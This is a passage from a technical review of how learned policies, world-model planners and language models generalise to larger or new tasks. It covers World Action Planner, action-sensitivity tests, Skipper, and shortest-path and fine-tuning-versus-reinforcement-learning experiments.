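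The results in Parking, where a car must leave a tight space, are more mixed. The gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. On average, neural policies succeeded in 86% of training attempts and 18% of test attempts, while programs succeeded in 26% and 16%. But two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 neural policies did.

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude from these comparisons that a representation generalises only if it can express a policy that generalises and the learning algorithm can find that policy. The graph network failed the first condition in Logistics, where no setting of its weights could express the required distinction, and the second in Spanner, where a suitable policy existed but training did not find it.

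Programs may still have an advantage when a task needs a data structure such as a queue. Rajabpour and colleagues designed a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall no longer gives the shortest path. A network with memory scored 0.09 even on the 20 × 20 training mazes. FunSearch, which uses a language model to write and improve programs, produced breadth-first search after 21 rounds and scored 1.00 on mazes of 100 × 100 cells. However, the comparison is uneven because breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, and because it is a textbook algorithm that the language model had very probably seen in training.

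### Small abstract state spaces

The Karel result suggests that a policy can generalise to larger instances because it receives less information. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) develops a theory of this effect, using a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent never sees its position and observes only whether its last move took it closer to the goal (warm) or further away (cold).

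In their experiment, a policy remembered the last *k* moves and signals and used a table to look up which action had most often been correct after that history. The table covered starting points up to three steps from the goal, and the test began 50 steps away. Memories of one or two steps led to many mistakes because they did not reveal the direction of the goal. Four steps worked best. With longer memories, the agent increasingly met histories missing from its table and had to move at random. With four moves and two signals, there are up to 8⁴ = 4,096 possible histories of four steps and almost 17 million of eight steps.

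Mustakim and Lehnert describe this trade-off with an upper bound on how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible one. Let *n* be the number of abstract states (here, remembered histories), *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of training steps. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

1/*n*ᴬ + (1 − *u*)ε + *u* + *B*, with *u* = (*n* − 1)/(*T* + *n* − 1).

The first term is the error from treating different situations as the same, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second, ε, is the error that remains in abstract states the agent encountered in training. The third, *u*, comes from states it never encountered. After 1,000 training steps, *u* is about 0.01 with 11 abstract states and 0.5 with 1,001. *B* covers cases where the same abstract state behaves differently in training and in the test, and reducing *n* does not necessarily fix this.

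The formula for *u* assumes that every pattern of visits to the abstract states is equally likely, which may not hold in real tasks. Mustakim and Lehnert also suggest that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. An upper bound cannot prove this, and the graph network is evidence against it. The network generalises by applying the same weights to every object, even though its lists of numbers can take an enormous range of values. A small set of abstract states is one way to generalise to larger instances, but apparently not the only one. The theory also does not explain how an agent would learn the right abstraction for itself.

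### The price of objects and predicates

In all these methods, people supply much of what makes generalisation possible. Planning researchers wrote the predicates and action descriptions of Blocksworld, and the designers of Karel's programming language chose checks such as "is the cell in front clear?". In Logistics, people provided the missing atom after working out why the policy failed.

The graph network also can't act without the action descriptions, which model what each action does, because it needs each possible next state to score the transition. It evaluates only one step ahead, much as Ruoss and colleagues' chess network scores each legal move, so it does not search in the usual sense. But each decision still takes longer as the number of possible moves grows.

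For the fetching robot, a vision system would have to turn camera images into atoms such as at(mug, shelf). If those atoms were wrong, even a policy that handles any number of objects would still fail. The choice of predicates also determines which changes the policy can handle. A thirteenth mug is one more object, but a wet floor changes the results of the robot's movements, and the policy cannot take this into account if no predicate describes wetness.

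Ståhlberg and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a known model of the domain. They point to methods that learn predicates and action descriptions from images or the structure of the state space. Such methods would reduce manual work, but the policy would then depend on whether the learned predicates and actions hold in new conditions.

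## Planning at decision time with a learned model of the environment

The graph network for Blocksworld scores possible next states, but people had to write the action descriptions that generate those states. An agent can instead learn from experience to predict the results of its actions. Before it acts, it can use this world model to compare plans of several steps. If the goal changes, the agent can make new plans with the same model.

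### The planning loop

Engineers call this method model-predictive control. It repeats five steps:

1. Propose candidate sequences of actions.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence would lead.
3. Score each predicted outcome against the goal.
4. Carry out the best sequence, or just the beginning of it.
5. Observe the real result and plan again from there.

Replanning limits the damage from prediction errors, because each new plan starts from an observation and not from an earlier prediction.

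The cross-entropy method is a standard way to search for good action sequences. It draws candidates at random from a normal distribution and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. It then sets the distribution's mean and spread to those of the candidates it kept, and draws again. Suppose a robot has to push a mug 30 centimetres and tries pushes of 10, 22, 34 and 50 centimetres in its model. The two best, 22 and 34, have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 6, so the next candidates cluster around 28.

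Nam and colleagues used this method to test world models. Their planner runs 30 rounds, drawing 300 candidate action sequences and keeping the best 30 in each, so a single plan requires predictions for 9,000 sequences. The agent carries out all 25 steps of the chosen sequence before it plans again.

In symbols, the planner looks for the actions *a*₀, …, *a*_{H−1} that minimise

cost(*ŝ*_H, *g*), where *ŝ*_{t+1} = *T̂*(*ŝ*_t, *a*_t).

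Here *T̂* is the world model, *ŝ*_H the predicted final state and *g* the goal. The goal appears only in the cost, so if somebody wants the mug in the sink instead of on the table, the cost changes but the model does not. A policy trained only to bring mugs to the table learns the best actions for that goal, many of which are wrong for the sink. A policy that takes the goal as an input can serve several goals, but training has to teach it the best actions for each kind of goal. Richens and colleagues proved that such a policy must contain much of the information in a world model if it handles enough goals well. The planner's advantage is that it can work out the best actions after it receives the goal.

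### How World Action Planner works

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) applies this loop to robot arms. A vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, suggests movements and evaluates the predicted results. A video generator with 1.3 billion parameters serves as the world model, and an ordinary controller turns target hand positions into motor commands. Where demonstrations exist, a small policy trained on them can take over local movements such as grasping.

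The world model receives the arm's movements as drawings rather than raw motor commands. Software calculates where the arm's joints will be and draws the arm as a skeleton in each camera view. Since the input already shows how the robot will move, the model only has to predict how everything else responds.

At the start of each part of a task, the system works as follows:

1. The vision-language model proposes actions from a short list: move, rotate, grasp and release. For a move, it marks the target in several camera images, and software calculates the position in space.
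2. The world model predicts a video of the movement. The vision-language model checks it for problems, such as a collision with the rim of a basket, and can shift the target by a fixed step along each axis.
3. Software places a grid of alternative targets around the corrected one, and the world model predicts the outcome of each. The vision-language model ranks the outcomes, and the robot carries out the best movement.

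If the robot has a grasping policy, the predicted videos in step 3 also show what that policy would do next. This helps because two hand positions near a mug can look equally good even though the policy can grasp the mug from only one of them. On a task with two mugs, the system succeeded in 28% of trials without predictions, 40% with the correction in step 2, 54% when the grid search was added, and 68% when the videos included the grasp.

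### Results against a fast policy

Zhang and colleagues compared the system with π₀.₅ and other methods in four settings. The table gives average success rates over 50 trials per task in simulation and 20 per task on the real robot.

| Method | Composed tasks | Moved objects | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10% | 0% |
| DREAMSTEER, which uses a world model to choose among actions sampled mainly from π₀.₅ | 20% | 10.7% | 18% | 5% |
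| Vision-language planner without predicted outcomes | 42% | 37.7% | 40% | 10% |
| World Action Planner | 72% | 82% | 78% | 65% |

Each of the five composed tasks joins two LIBERO tasks that the policies had learned separately. π₀.₅ succeeded 95.8% of the time on the separate tasks. On the composed tasks, it received the instruction for one part at a time, but it usually completed the first part and then stopped moving. No demonstration had included the movement from the end of one task to the start of another. Its highest success rate was 44%, on the task of putting a bowl in a drawer and then closing the drawer, which was already nearby. It never exceeded 4% on the other four tasks.

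In the six tasks with moved objects, π₀.₅ reached for the old positions, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. World Action Planner's own grasping policy, trained on five demonstrations per task in the original layout, could not complete these tasks alone. The policy could still grasp an object once the planner had brought the hand close. Planning can therefore extend the use of a narrow policy by moving the robot into situations like those in the policy's training.

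The world model received further training before it was tested on new tasks, so the results are not zero-shot. It trained on 50 exploratory attempts per setting in simulation, or on 10 failed attempts with the real robot. π₀.₅ trained on the same attempts, which put it at a disadvantage because a policy that imitates ten failures is unlikely to succeed. Its 0% success rate is therefore weak evidence about fast policies in general. The comparison does illustrate a practical advantage of world models, which can learn from failures as well as successes because a failed attempt still accurately shows what happens when, for example, a can hits the rim of a basket. After training on failures with a green can, the robot placed the green can correctly in 70% of trials and a purple can in 60%.

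A version of the planner that does not predict outcomes uses the same vision-language model, controller and grasping policy but carries out each proposal directly. It achieves about half of the full planner's gain over π₀.₅ on composed tasks (32 of 62 percentage points) and 45% of the gain on moved objects (36 of 80), but only 10 of 65 points on the real robot. Although its instructions warned about collisions, it kept hitting the rim of the basket. General knowledge about scenes and tasks explains much of the improvement in simulation, while predicting physical outcomes mattered most on the real robot.

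DREAMSTEER's low scores show that a world model is of limited use when the policy proposes poor candidate actions. If nearly all of them aim at an object's old position, choosing the best one rarely helps.

### The time each decision takes

The world model takes about 17 seconds on an A100 graphics processor to predict one second of video. Checking and correcting a proposal takes about 30 seconds, including running the vision-language model, and the grid search adds another 2 to 3 minutes. With the correction but no grid search, the real robot took about 2 minutes to complete a task. In Feng and colleagues' tests, π₀ finished simulated LIBERO tasks in about 8 seconds.

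At 17 seconds per prediction, evaluating 9,000 candidates one after another would take more than 42 hours, so World Action Planner has to search with very few. Zhang and colleagues compared it with VLMPC, a planner that samples movements at random around a proposal. They gave VLMPC an advantage by letting it see the true outcomes from the simulator:

| Method | Composed tasks | Moved objects | New tasks, simulated |
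|---|---|---|---|
| VLMPC, 8 samples | 36% | 38.3% | 64% |
| VLMPC, 16 samples | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| World Action Planner, 1 predicted movement | 58% | 66% | 65% |
| World Action Planner, 6 predicted movements | 72% | 82% | 78% |

The vision-language model can raise the target after a single prediction shows that the arm will hit the basket. Random samples often repeat the same collision, but on the new tasks, trying 16 of them worked almost as well as correcting the plan this way.

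The system plans only at the start of each part of a task, so the robot does not have to wait before every movement. Faster video generation would shorten the delays. Engineers can also train a fast network to copy a planner's decisions.

### Theorems on planning and imitation

Zhang and colleagues also analyse when planning should transfer between tasks better than imitation. They consider *C* tasks with the same *S* states, *A* actions and transition probabilities but different rewards. An episode has *H* steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and each learner gets *K* training episodes. The imitator sees an expert's actions. The planner explores without seeing them and estimates the transition probabilities. It can calculate the reward for any task, so it then plans for whichever one it faces.

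Leaving out constants and logarithms, the planner's return falls short of the best possible one by at most

√(*H*⁵*S*²*A* / *K*)

on every task. For any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least

min(*H*, *HSC* / *K*).

Only the imitator's bound contains the number of tasks. A robot that sees a glass slide off a tilted tray learns something relevant to every task that involves the tray. But a demonstration shows the right action only for its own task, so *K* demonstrations spread over *C* tasks give each task an average of *K*/*C*.

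Planning does not always need less data. To come within ε of the best return, the planner needs about *H*⁵*S*²*A*/ε² episodes, whereas the imitator needs at least about *HSC*/ε. The planner's number is smaller only when

*C* > *H*⁴*SA* / ε.

With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the threshold is a million tasks. Planning may win with far fewer tasks in practice, since the planner's figure is an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues argue that a robot with an open-ended list of written requests faces enough tasks for planning to win. But they tested only 15 tasks, so the theorem does not explain the size of the gaps they measured.

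The imitator's bound also describes an extreme case. In the proof, the expert's actions are random and independent for each task, so a demonstration of one task gives no information about another. Real tasks have more in common. For example, Korniak and colleagues found that practice with spatulas helped a robot pick up forks and knives.

The planner's advantage in this theorem depends on knowing the rewards. In the extreme case, actions never change the state, so giving the imitator the true transition probabilities would not help it. If the planner had to learn the reward for each task separately, it would face the same lower bound as the imitator. World Action Planner avoids this by having the vision-language model judge whether a predicted outcome fulfils a request, which works only if the model's judgements are reliable for unseen tasks.

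Another theorem covers learners that start without the rewards and receive a numerical description of each task. In its main example, the reward depends on this description in a simple way, but the best action switches 2*A* times as the description changes. A policy that scores actions with a polynomial of degree less than *A* cannot switch that often, however many demonstrations it has. A planner only has to learn the simple reward and the dynamics, because it calculates the best action when it needs it. The example shows that the right policy for many tasks can be more complicated than the model from which a planner would derive it. It does not rule out fast policies, because a more flexible network might represent the right policy.

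For a single decision by World Action Planner, Zhang and colleagues bound the loss, up to constant factors, by

*r* · *N*^(−1/*d*) + max(0, *e*_proposal − *R* − *r*) + *e*_correction + *e*_model + *e*_ranking.

*N* is the number of candidates in the grid search, and *d* is the number of dimensions of the target. The grid search can cover a distance *r*, and the earlier correction can cover a distance *R*. Each *e* is the error of one component. Halving the term with *N* requires 8 times as many candidates when the target is a position in space (*d* = 3) and 64 times as many when the search also includes rotation (*d* = 6). Adding candidates does not reduce the errors of the world model or the vision-language model.

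The vision-language model chose the best candidate once from predicted videos and once from the simulator's true outcomes, to test whether prediction errors affected the ranking. The two choices agreed in 78% to 90% of cases, compared with 44% to 64% when the predictions came from a world model that receives actions as plain numbers. Agreement does not prove that the choices were good, because the vision-language model could make the same mistake both times.

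### Predictions that do not depend on the action

A planner also needs correct predictions for actions that an expert would never take, which recordings of experts may not teach. Suppose the expert always takes the action π(*s*) in state *s*, and let *T* be the true dynamics. The predictor

*T̂*(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, π(*s*))

makes no errors on the recordings, but its predictions do not depend on the action *a* at all. A planner that used it would see the same outcome for every candidate and have no basis for choosing.

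Nam and colleagues looked for this problem in models trained on expert recordings. Their action-sensitivity test keeps a recorded state fixed and replaces the recorded action *a* with each of nine others, all within the range of familiar actions. It then measures how much the model's internal representation φ of the prediction changes on average:

sensitivity(*s*) = average over *a*′ of ‖φ(*s*, *a*) − φ(*s*, *a*′)‖.

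In all four environments, sensitivity was lower where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, such as far from the block in Push-T. A model that had partly learned to predict the expert's usual next step would show this pattern. However, low sensitivity is not necessarily an error, since different actions can have similar results.

The consequences appear in Avoid-T, where the agent must move to a corner without touching the block. The table shows how often planning succeeded with three models that learned from images and a fourth that received the true physical state. All four trained only on the original tasks, Push-T, Insert-Peg and Cube.

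| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | Sensorimotor World Model | Model with true states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 85% | 74% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T (free movement) | 27% | 11% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack-T: put the block on the target at a new angle (contact) | 46% | 41% | 32% | 71% |
| Push the block away from the target (contact) | 57% | 42% | 51% | 81% |
| Insert-Peg | 27% | 35% | 70% | 74% |
| Move around the box without touching the peg (free movement) | 28% | 37% | 74% | 92% |
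| Extract the peg (contact) | 6% | 11% | 24% | 17% |
| Cube | 31% | 60% | 73% | 30% |
| Move without the cube (free movement) | 7% | 89% | 75% | 95% |
| Grip the cube diagonally (contact) | 27% | 55% | 52% | 19% |

The model given true states uses the same type of prediction network as LeWorldModel and learned from equally one-sided recordings, but succeeded in every Avoid-T trial. The expert's habits alone therefore cannot explain LeWorldModel's drop to 27%. Learning from images is harder because familiar positions can combine into unfamiliar images, and because the planner measures distance to the goal in the model's internal representation, which may not match physical distance. In a navigation task with two rooms, LeWorldModel predicted movements along a new kind of route about as accurately as before, but planning success fell from 89% to 81%.

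The Sensorimotor World Model solved Avoid-T easily. Its training adds a requirement that another network can infer the action from two consecutive internal states, which forces those states to keep information about what the action changed. The model also uses a shorter history than LeWorldModel, so this requirement may not be the only reason for the difference. The Sensorimotor World Model did not solve the contact tasks either, and its success rate on Stack-T was only 32%.

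The gap between free movement and contact in the last column is probably due in part to task difficulty, since moving to a corner is easier than stacking blocks. However, prediction errors on the Push-T variants show a gap in the same direction. The error over five steps was 1.2 times as large on Avoid-T as on the original task, and 476 times as large on Stack-T.

Larger prediction errors do not always make planning fail. When the arm moved without the cube, the error was 14 times as large as on the original task, but planning success rose from 30% to 95%. Many routes lead to a goal in free space and the planner has to find only one, whereas pushing a block into place allows fewer mistakes.

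### When familiar parts are enough

Nam and colleagues describe one condition under which a world model can handle new combinations of states and actions. It assumes that the next value of each part of the state, *z*ₖ, depends on only a few inputs, *u*ₖ:

next *z*ₖ = *T*_{k,r}(*u*ₖ).

The subscript *r* stands for the current type of interaction, such as free movement or contact. If every *u*ₖ in the test lies within the range covered in training for that type of interaction, the model never has to extrapolate, even if the full combination of state and action is new. Suppose the model has learned the right rule for each part, with an error of at most εₖ on the training range. Its total error is then at most

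√(ε₁² + ε₂² + …).

With four parts and an error of at most 0.05 for each, the total is at most 0.1.

Avoid-T shows why free movement is a favourable case for a learned model. The agent's next position depends on its current position and its action but not on the block. If the block lies in different places in different recordings, the expert will have moved from the same position in many directions. Each pair of position and action is then familiar, and only its combination with the block's position is new. But when the agent touches the block, the result depends jointly on the block's angle, the point of contact and the direction of the push. A new goal may require a combination of these that no recording contains, such as a diagonal grip on a cube.

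The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Nam and colleagues do not claim that expert recordings or ordinary training satisfy it. A network that receives the whole state may still use the block's position to predict the agent's movement, because the two are correlated in the recordings. Engineers could reduce this risk by limiting which parts of the state the model can use for each prediction.

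### Attention and subgoals

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) builds such a limit into a planning agent. An attention mechanism selects a few objects that matter for the action under consideration, and the model predicts changes using only those. If an agent is about to step forward, for example, the cell in front of it matters but most of the grid does not. Selecting 8 of 64 objects also reduces computation, because the network compares 512 pairs instead of 4,096.

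The agents had to cross grids containing deadly lava. Every training episode used a new grid, but the agent always travelled between the left and right edges. In the tests, it had to travel between the top and bottom edges, with varying amounts of lava. Agents with and without planning learned the training task equally well. In the tests, the planning agent that used attention to select objects did best, ahead of an otherwise identical planner that considered every object. Selecting 4 or 8 objects worked better than selecting 2 or 16.

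Zhao also tested using a model only during training, to generate extra practice for a policy. Even with a perfect model, this did not significantly improve performance on the new layouts compared with a policy without a model. The extra practice used the same kind of layout as the rest of the training. Planning at decision time could instead use the model on the new layout.

The planner had to rely on a learned estimate of how promising each state was. On new layouts, using this estimate to choose which branches to search worked significantly worse than choosing them at random. A good world model is therefore not enough if the method of guiding the search does not generalise beyond the training distribution.

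Prediction errors accumulate over long tasks. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with Skipper, an agent that plans over subgoals instead of single actions. A generator proposes possible future states, called checkpoints, and a pruning step keeps a well-spaced selection. For each pair of checkpoints, Skipper estimates the travel time and the reward along the way, using only the relevant parts of the state. It finds the best route through the resulting small graph, and a low-level policy then takes the agent to the next checkpoint.

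Skipper's plans are only as good as these estimates. Let ε_v be the error in the estimated rewards, as a share of the maximum value, and ε_γ the error in the estimated discounts, which reflect travel time. For small errors, the estimated value of a plan is off by at most about

ε_v / (1 − γ) + ε_γ / (1 − γ)²

of the maximum. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and a discount error of 0.001 each add 0.1. Errors in travel time therefore matter more, especially for distant goals, where γ must be close to 1.

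Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on 50 lava mazes of 12 × 12 cells and tested it on new mazes with less or more lava. It succeeded significantly more often than a policy without planning or two other planners that use subgoals. One of those planners, Director, did well when trained in a single maze but got worse quickly as the number of training mazes grew. Skipper did best when it built a new graph each time it replanned, probably because this made it less likely to get stuck with a bad one.

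The policy without planning reached a similar level only when every training episode used a new maze. Planning can therefore replace some of the variety in training, which helps when new environments are hard to create, but not all of it, since Skipper also did badly after training in one maze. A new maze in every episode was not enough in Zhao's experiments, where the direction of travel also changed.

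Skipper sometimes headed for impossible checkpoints that its generator had proposed. Zhao and colleagues made this less frequent by including such checkpoints when training the estimates of travel time and reward. Zhao later added a separate network that judges whether the agent can reach a proposed state, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

### When planning moves the problem to the model

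A system that plans does not have to learn the best actions for every goal in advance. It must instead predict the results of actions, judge outcomes and propose good candidate actions, and each of these abilities has to extend to the new task. This is easier when the goals vary but the dynamics stay the same, because every experience can then improve the same model, as in Zhang and colleagues' first theorem.

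The training data for the model must also include more than expert behaviour. World Action Planner's model learned from demonstrations with random disturbances and from failed attempts, and its input showed the arm's future position directly. Both choices make it harder for a model to rely on predicting what an expert would do. The models that Nam and colleagues tested learned from goal-directed recordings, and most of them received actions only as numbers. These differences may explain why planning worked so much better in World Action Planner than in Nam and colleagues' study, but the tasks and models also differed in many other ways.

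Planning alone does not protect a robot when the dynamics change, for example because the floor is wet. The fetching robot can at least compare its predictions with what happens and correct the model, as SCOUT does with hidden properties such as friction. New kinds of contact are similarly difficult, even when the physics is unchanged. For a robot that may receive any request in a familiar kitchen, recordings of varied and clumsy handling could therefore help its planner more than further flawless demonstrations of the same few tasks.

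## Language models that reason or adapt at test time

World Action Planner uses a language model to propose movements and judge predicted results. A language model can also do slow computation itself by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, making several attempts, or using feedback on one attempt to improve the next. The same network can then solve problems that it gets wrong when it answers directly.

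### What written steps and repeated attempts add

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation. If the model writes down an intermediate result, every later pass can use it as input, and the total computation can grow with the problem. This probably explains why Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models handled new sequences of ciphers so much better than the ones that answered directly.

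Repeated attempts help if something can recognise a right answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

which is 97% for *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10. Without a check, one can take the most common answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

Early experiments on finding routes through grids showed the benefits and limits of these methods. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Path Planners?*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) found that GPT-4 showed promise when it alternated between reasoning and moving, but still failed at long-term planning. Smaller models that they fine-tuned on the task did well on familiar kinds of grid but struggled with larger ones. *Can LLMs plan paths with extra hints from solvers?* (2024) found that hints from a conventional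 solver generally helped, but the Gemini and Claude models of the time still failed to get through a canyon after 20 rounds of feedback. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) reports that a model did better on unfamiliar grids after it was trained to write out a map of the grid before planning.

### Shortest paths on unseen maps

In most such experiments, nobody knows exactly what the models saw in training. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on artificial maps.

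Each map is a grid of points with some connections blocked. The training map has 50 × 40 points. In the first stage, the model learned which points are neighbours from random walks on all the maps, including the test maps. These walks were much longer than any path in the second stage, so that the model could not learn the answers from them. In the second stage, the model learned shortest paths on the training map only. Each question gives a start and an end point, and the answer is a list of compass directions. The model answers without reasoning first, and any shortest route counts as correct.

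On three test maps that shared no points with the training map, the model found a shortest path 94% of the time, even when the second stage had used only a small part of the training map. The model had already learned from random walks on the test maps, but it had learned to find short routes only on the training map. That skill carried over to the test maps.

The model did much worse on paths longer than those in the second stage, even on the training map. One possible reason is that long paths give the model more chances to make a mistake. To test this, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts, both within the training length, and asked the model for each part separately.

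| Result | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, in cases where both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The figures are linked by

*P*(whole) = *P*(whole | both parts) · *P*(both parts) + *P*(whole, but not both parts).

For the longer group, this is 0.589 × 0.796 + 0.061 = 0.530. If the first factor had stayed at 0.811, the model would have succeeded 71% of the time. About 18 of the 24 points lost between the two groups therefore come from cases where the model can solve both parts but not the whole. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model has learned a rule that works but applies it less reliably as the answer gets longer.

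Given a point halfway along the shortest path, the model could solve the two halves separately and succeed in about 80% of the longer cases instead of 53%. But finding such a point is a large part of the problem. In a planning agent, Skipper's checkpoints provide these intermediate points.

The answer format may also make long paths harder. The model writes only directions, so it has to work out its current position from all the moves so far. Tong and colleagues chose this format to stop the model from memorising sequences of point names. A model that wrote down its position after every move would have less to keep track of, but Tong and colleagues tested only direct answers.

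Tong and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and took either the most common or the shortest. This raised success rates, but they still fell steeply as paths got longer.

*Leveraging the Inductive Bias of Large Language Models for Abstract Textual Reasoning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in an older language model. After training on maps with three to eight rooms, the model could handle any number of rooms, but not plans with more steps than those in training.

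### Which examples to train on

Tong and colleagues also varied the training data while keeping the number of examples fixed. When that number was small, training on one answer to each of many questions gave 94% success on new maps, whereas training on 32 answers to each of fewer questions gave 82%.

They then separated two properties of the questions. Coverage is the share of the map's points that appear in any question. Diversity is the average number of destinations paired with each starting point. Once coverage reached about 64%, success levelled off at around 90% whether each start had 4 destinations or 128. With low coverage, no amount of diversity raised success to that level, and very high diversity sometimes made results worse. With only one or two destinations per start, success stayed lower even at high coverage. Performance on Redhardt and colleagues' modular tasks also suffered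 when a part was missing or very rare.

A small experiment with school-style mathematics supports the same conclusion. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 worked solutions per topic, except for probability, which had about 200. Coverage here means the number of different sets of operations, such as "multiply and subtract", that the problems require.

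| Training data | Probability | Gain | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Many sets of operations | 79% | 82% | 77% |
| Fewer sets, more problems for each | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| Fewer problems, ten solutions for each | 77% | 72% | 70% |

Longer paths needed a different remedy. For paths of 30 steps, adding a few examples with 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, raised success to nearly 90%. Adding many more examples with 22 or 24 steps helped little, and adding paths of 80 steps made performance worse. The fix therefore requires knowing roughly how long the task will be. It also puts 30-step paths within the training range, so the model has not learned to extrapolate.

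### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Developers adapt language models to a task in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token, much as behaviour cloning reproduces an expert's actions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a model with 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. One task was a card game in which the model must use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model gave its moves as compass directions in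 training and as "left" or "right" in the test. Both training methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

| Test under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

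The navigation figures are the share of individual moves that were correct. Supervised fine-tuning destroyed an ability the model already had. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability and improved it slightly, but 15% in the card game is far from mastery of the rule.

The difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning was larger when appearance changed. Reinforcement learning on black cards raised the model's success with red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

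Feedback contributed to these results. A program checked each answer and identified any errors, and the model could then try again. For the same total computation, reinforcement learning raised success in the text card game under the new rule by 0.5 points with one check per problem and by 6 points with ten.

The reward alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning did better, because under the training rule, a model that reads the rule earns the same reward as one that always counts a king as 10, like the tied policies in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment. Reinforcement learning probably did better because it strengthens answers the model already gives, so an existing tendency to read the rule can survive. Two of Chu and colleagues' other findings fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning failed when the original model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards, so the model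 had to be fine-tuned first. It also failed to restore performance under the new rule after too much fine-tuning, when the model had already settled on the training rule.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested the comparison on SCAN and three other sets of sentences that a model must translate into commands or formal expressions. For each training question, their method samples eight answers and gives answer *i* the score

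(*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of the eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer scores 1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing, so here too it needed some fine-tuning first.

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on every test for both models, usually by one to five points. The largest gain came on SCAN commands that require longer action sequences than those in training. The table shows how often at least one of several sampled answers to these commands was right. The partial-credit reward also gives credit for correct parts and a correct overall pattern.

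| Training | 1 answer | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, partial credit | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

When reinforcement learning gave partial credit, the model's first answer was as good as the best of ten from the fine-tuned model, but its own best of ten hardly improved. Reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to choose answers it could already produce. Fu and Liu also found that the fine-tuned model's mistakes contained more of the phrases common in training. Under both methods, accuracy fell as the required sequence got longer.

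In the shortest-path study, reinforcement learning never beat the best fine-tuned model on new maps or longer paths. Its advantage was stability. Fine-tuning for too long made results much worse, but reinforcement learning could continue for 20 passes through the data without harm. Tong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helps most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check. In their task, by contrast, a program can produce perfect examples.

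Better training examples can also narrow the gap in generalisation between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites cases where fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning, and proposes filtering the training examples to improve generalisation. By contrast, *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mazes gave a vision-language model partial success on routes longer than those in training, while fine-tuning gave it little.

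The claim in Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too strong. Fine-tuning on narrow examples can erase a more general skill, and reinforcement learning is less likely to do so. But Korniak and colleagues found that robots trained by reinforcement learning on a single task got worse at handling other objects.

### Updating the weights for one task

Test-time training updates a network's weights for the task at hand before the system answers, whereas written reasoning leaves them unchanged. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work on local learning in 1992. In 2020, Sun and co-authors used it to adapt image classifiers to changed conditions.

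Adapting language models at test time became popular through ARC, a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. For example, a puzzle might require filling every closed shape with red. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorising rules from other puzzles helps little.

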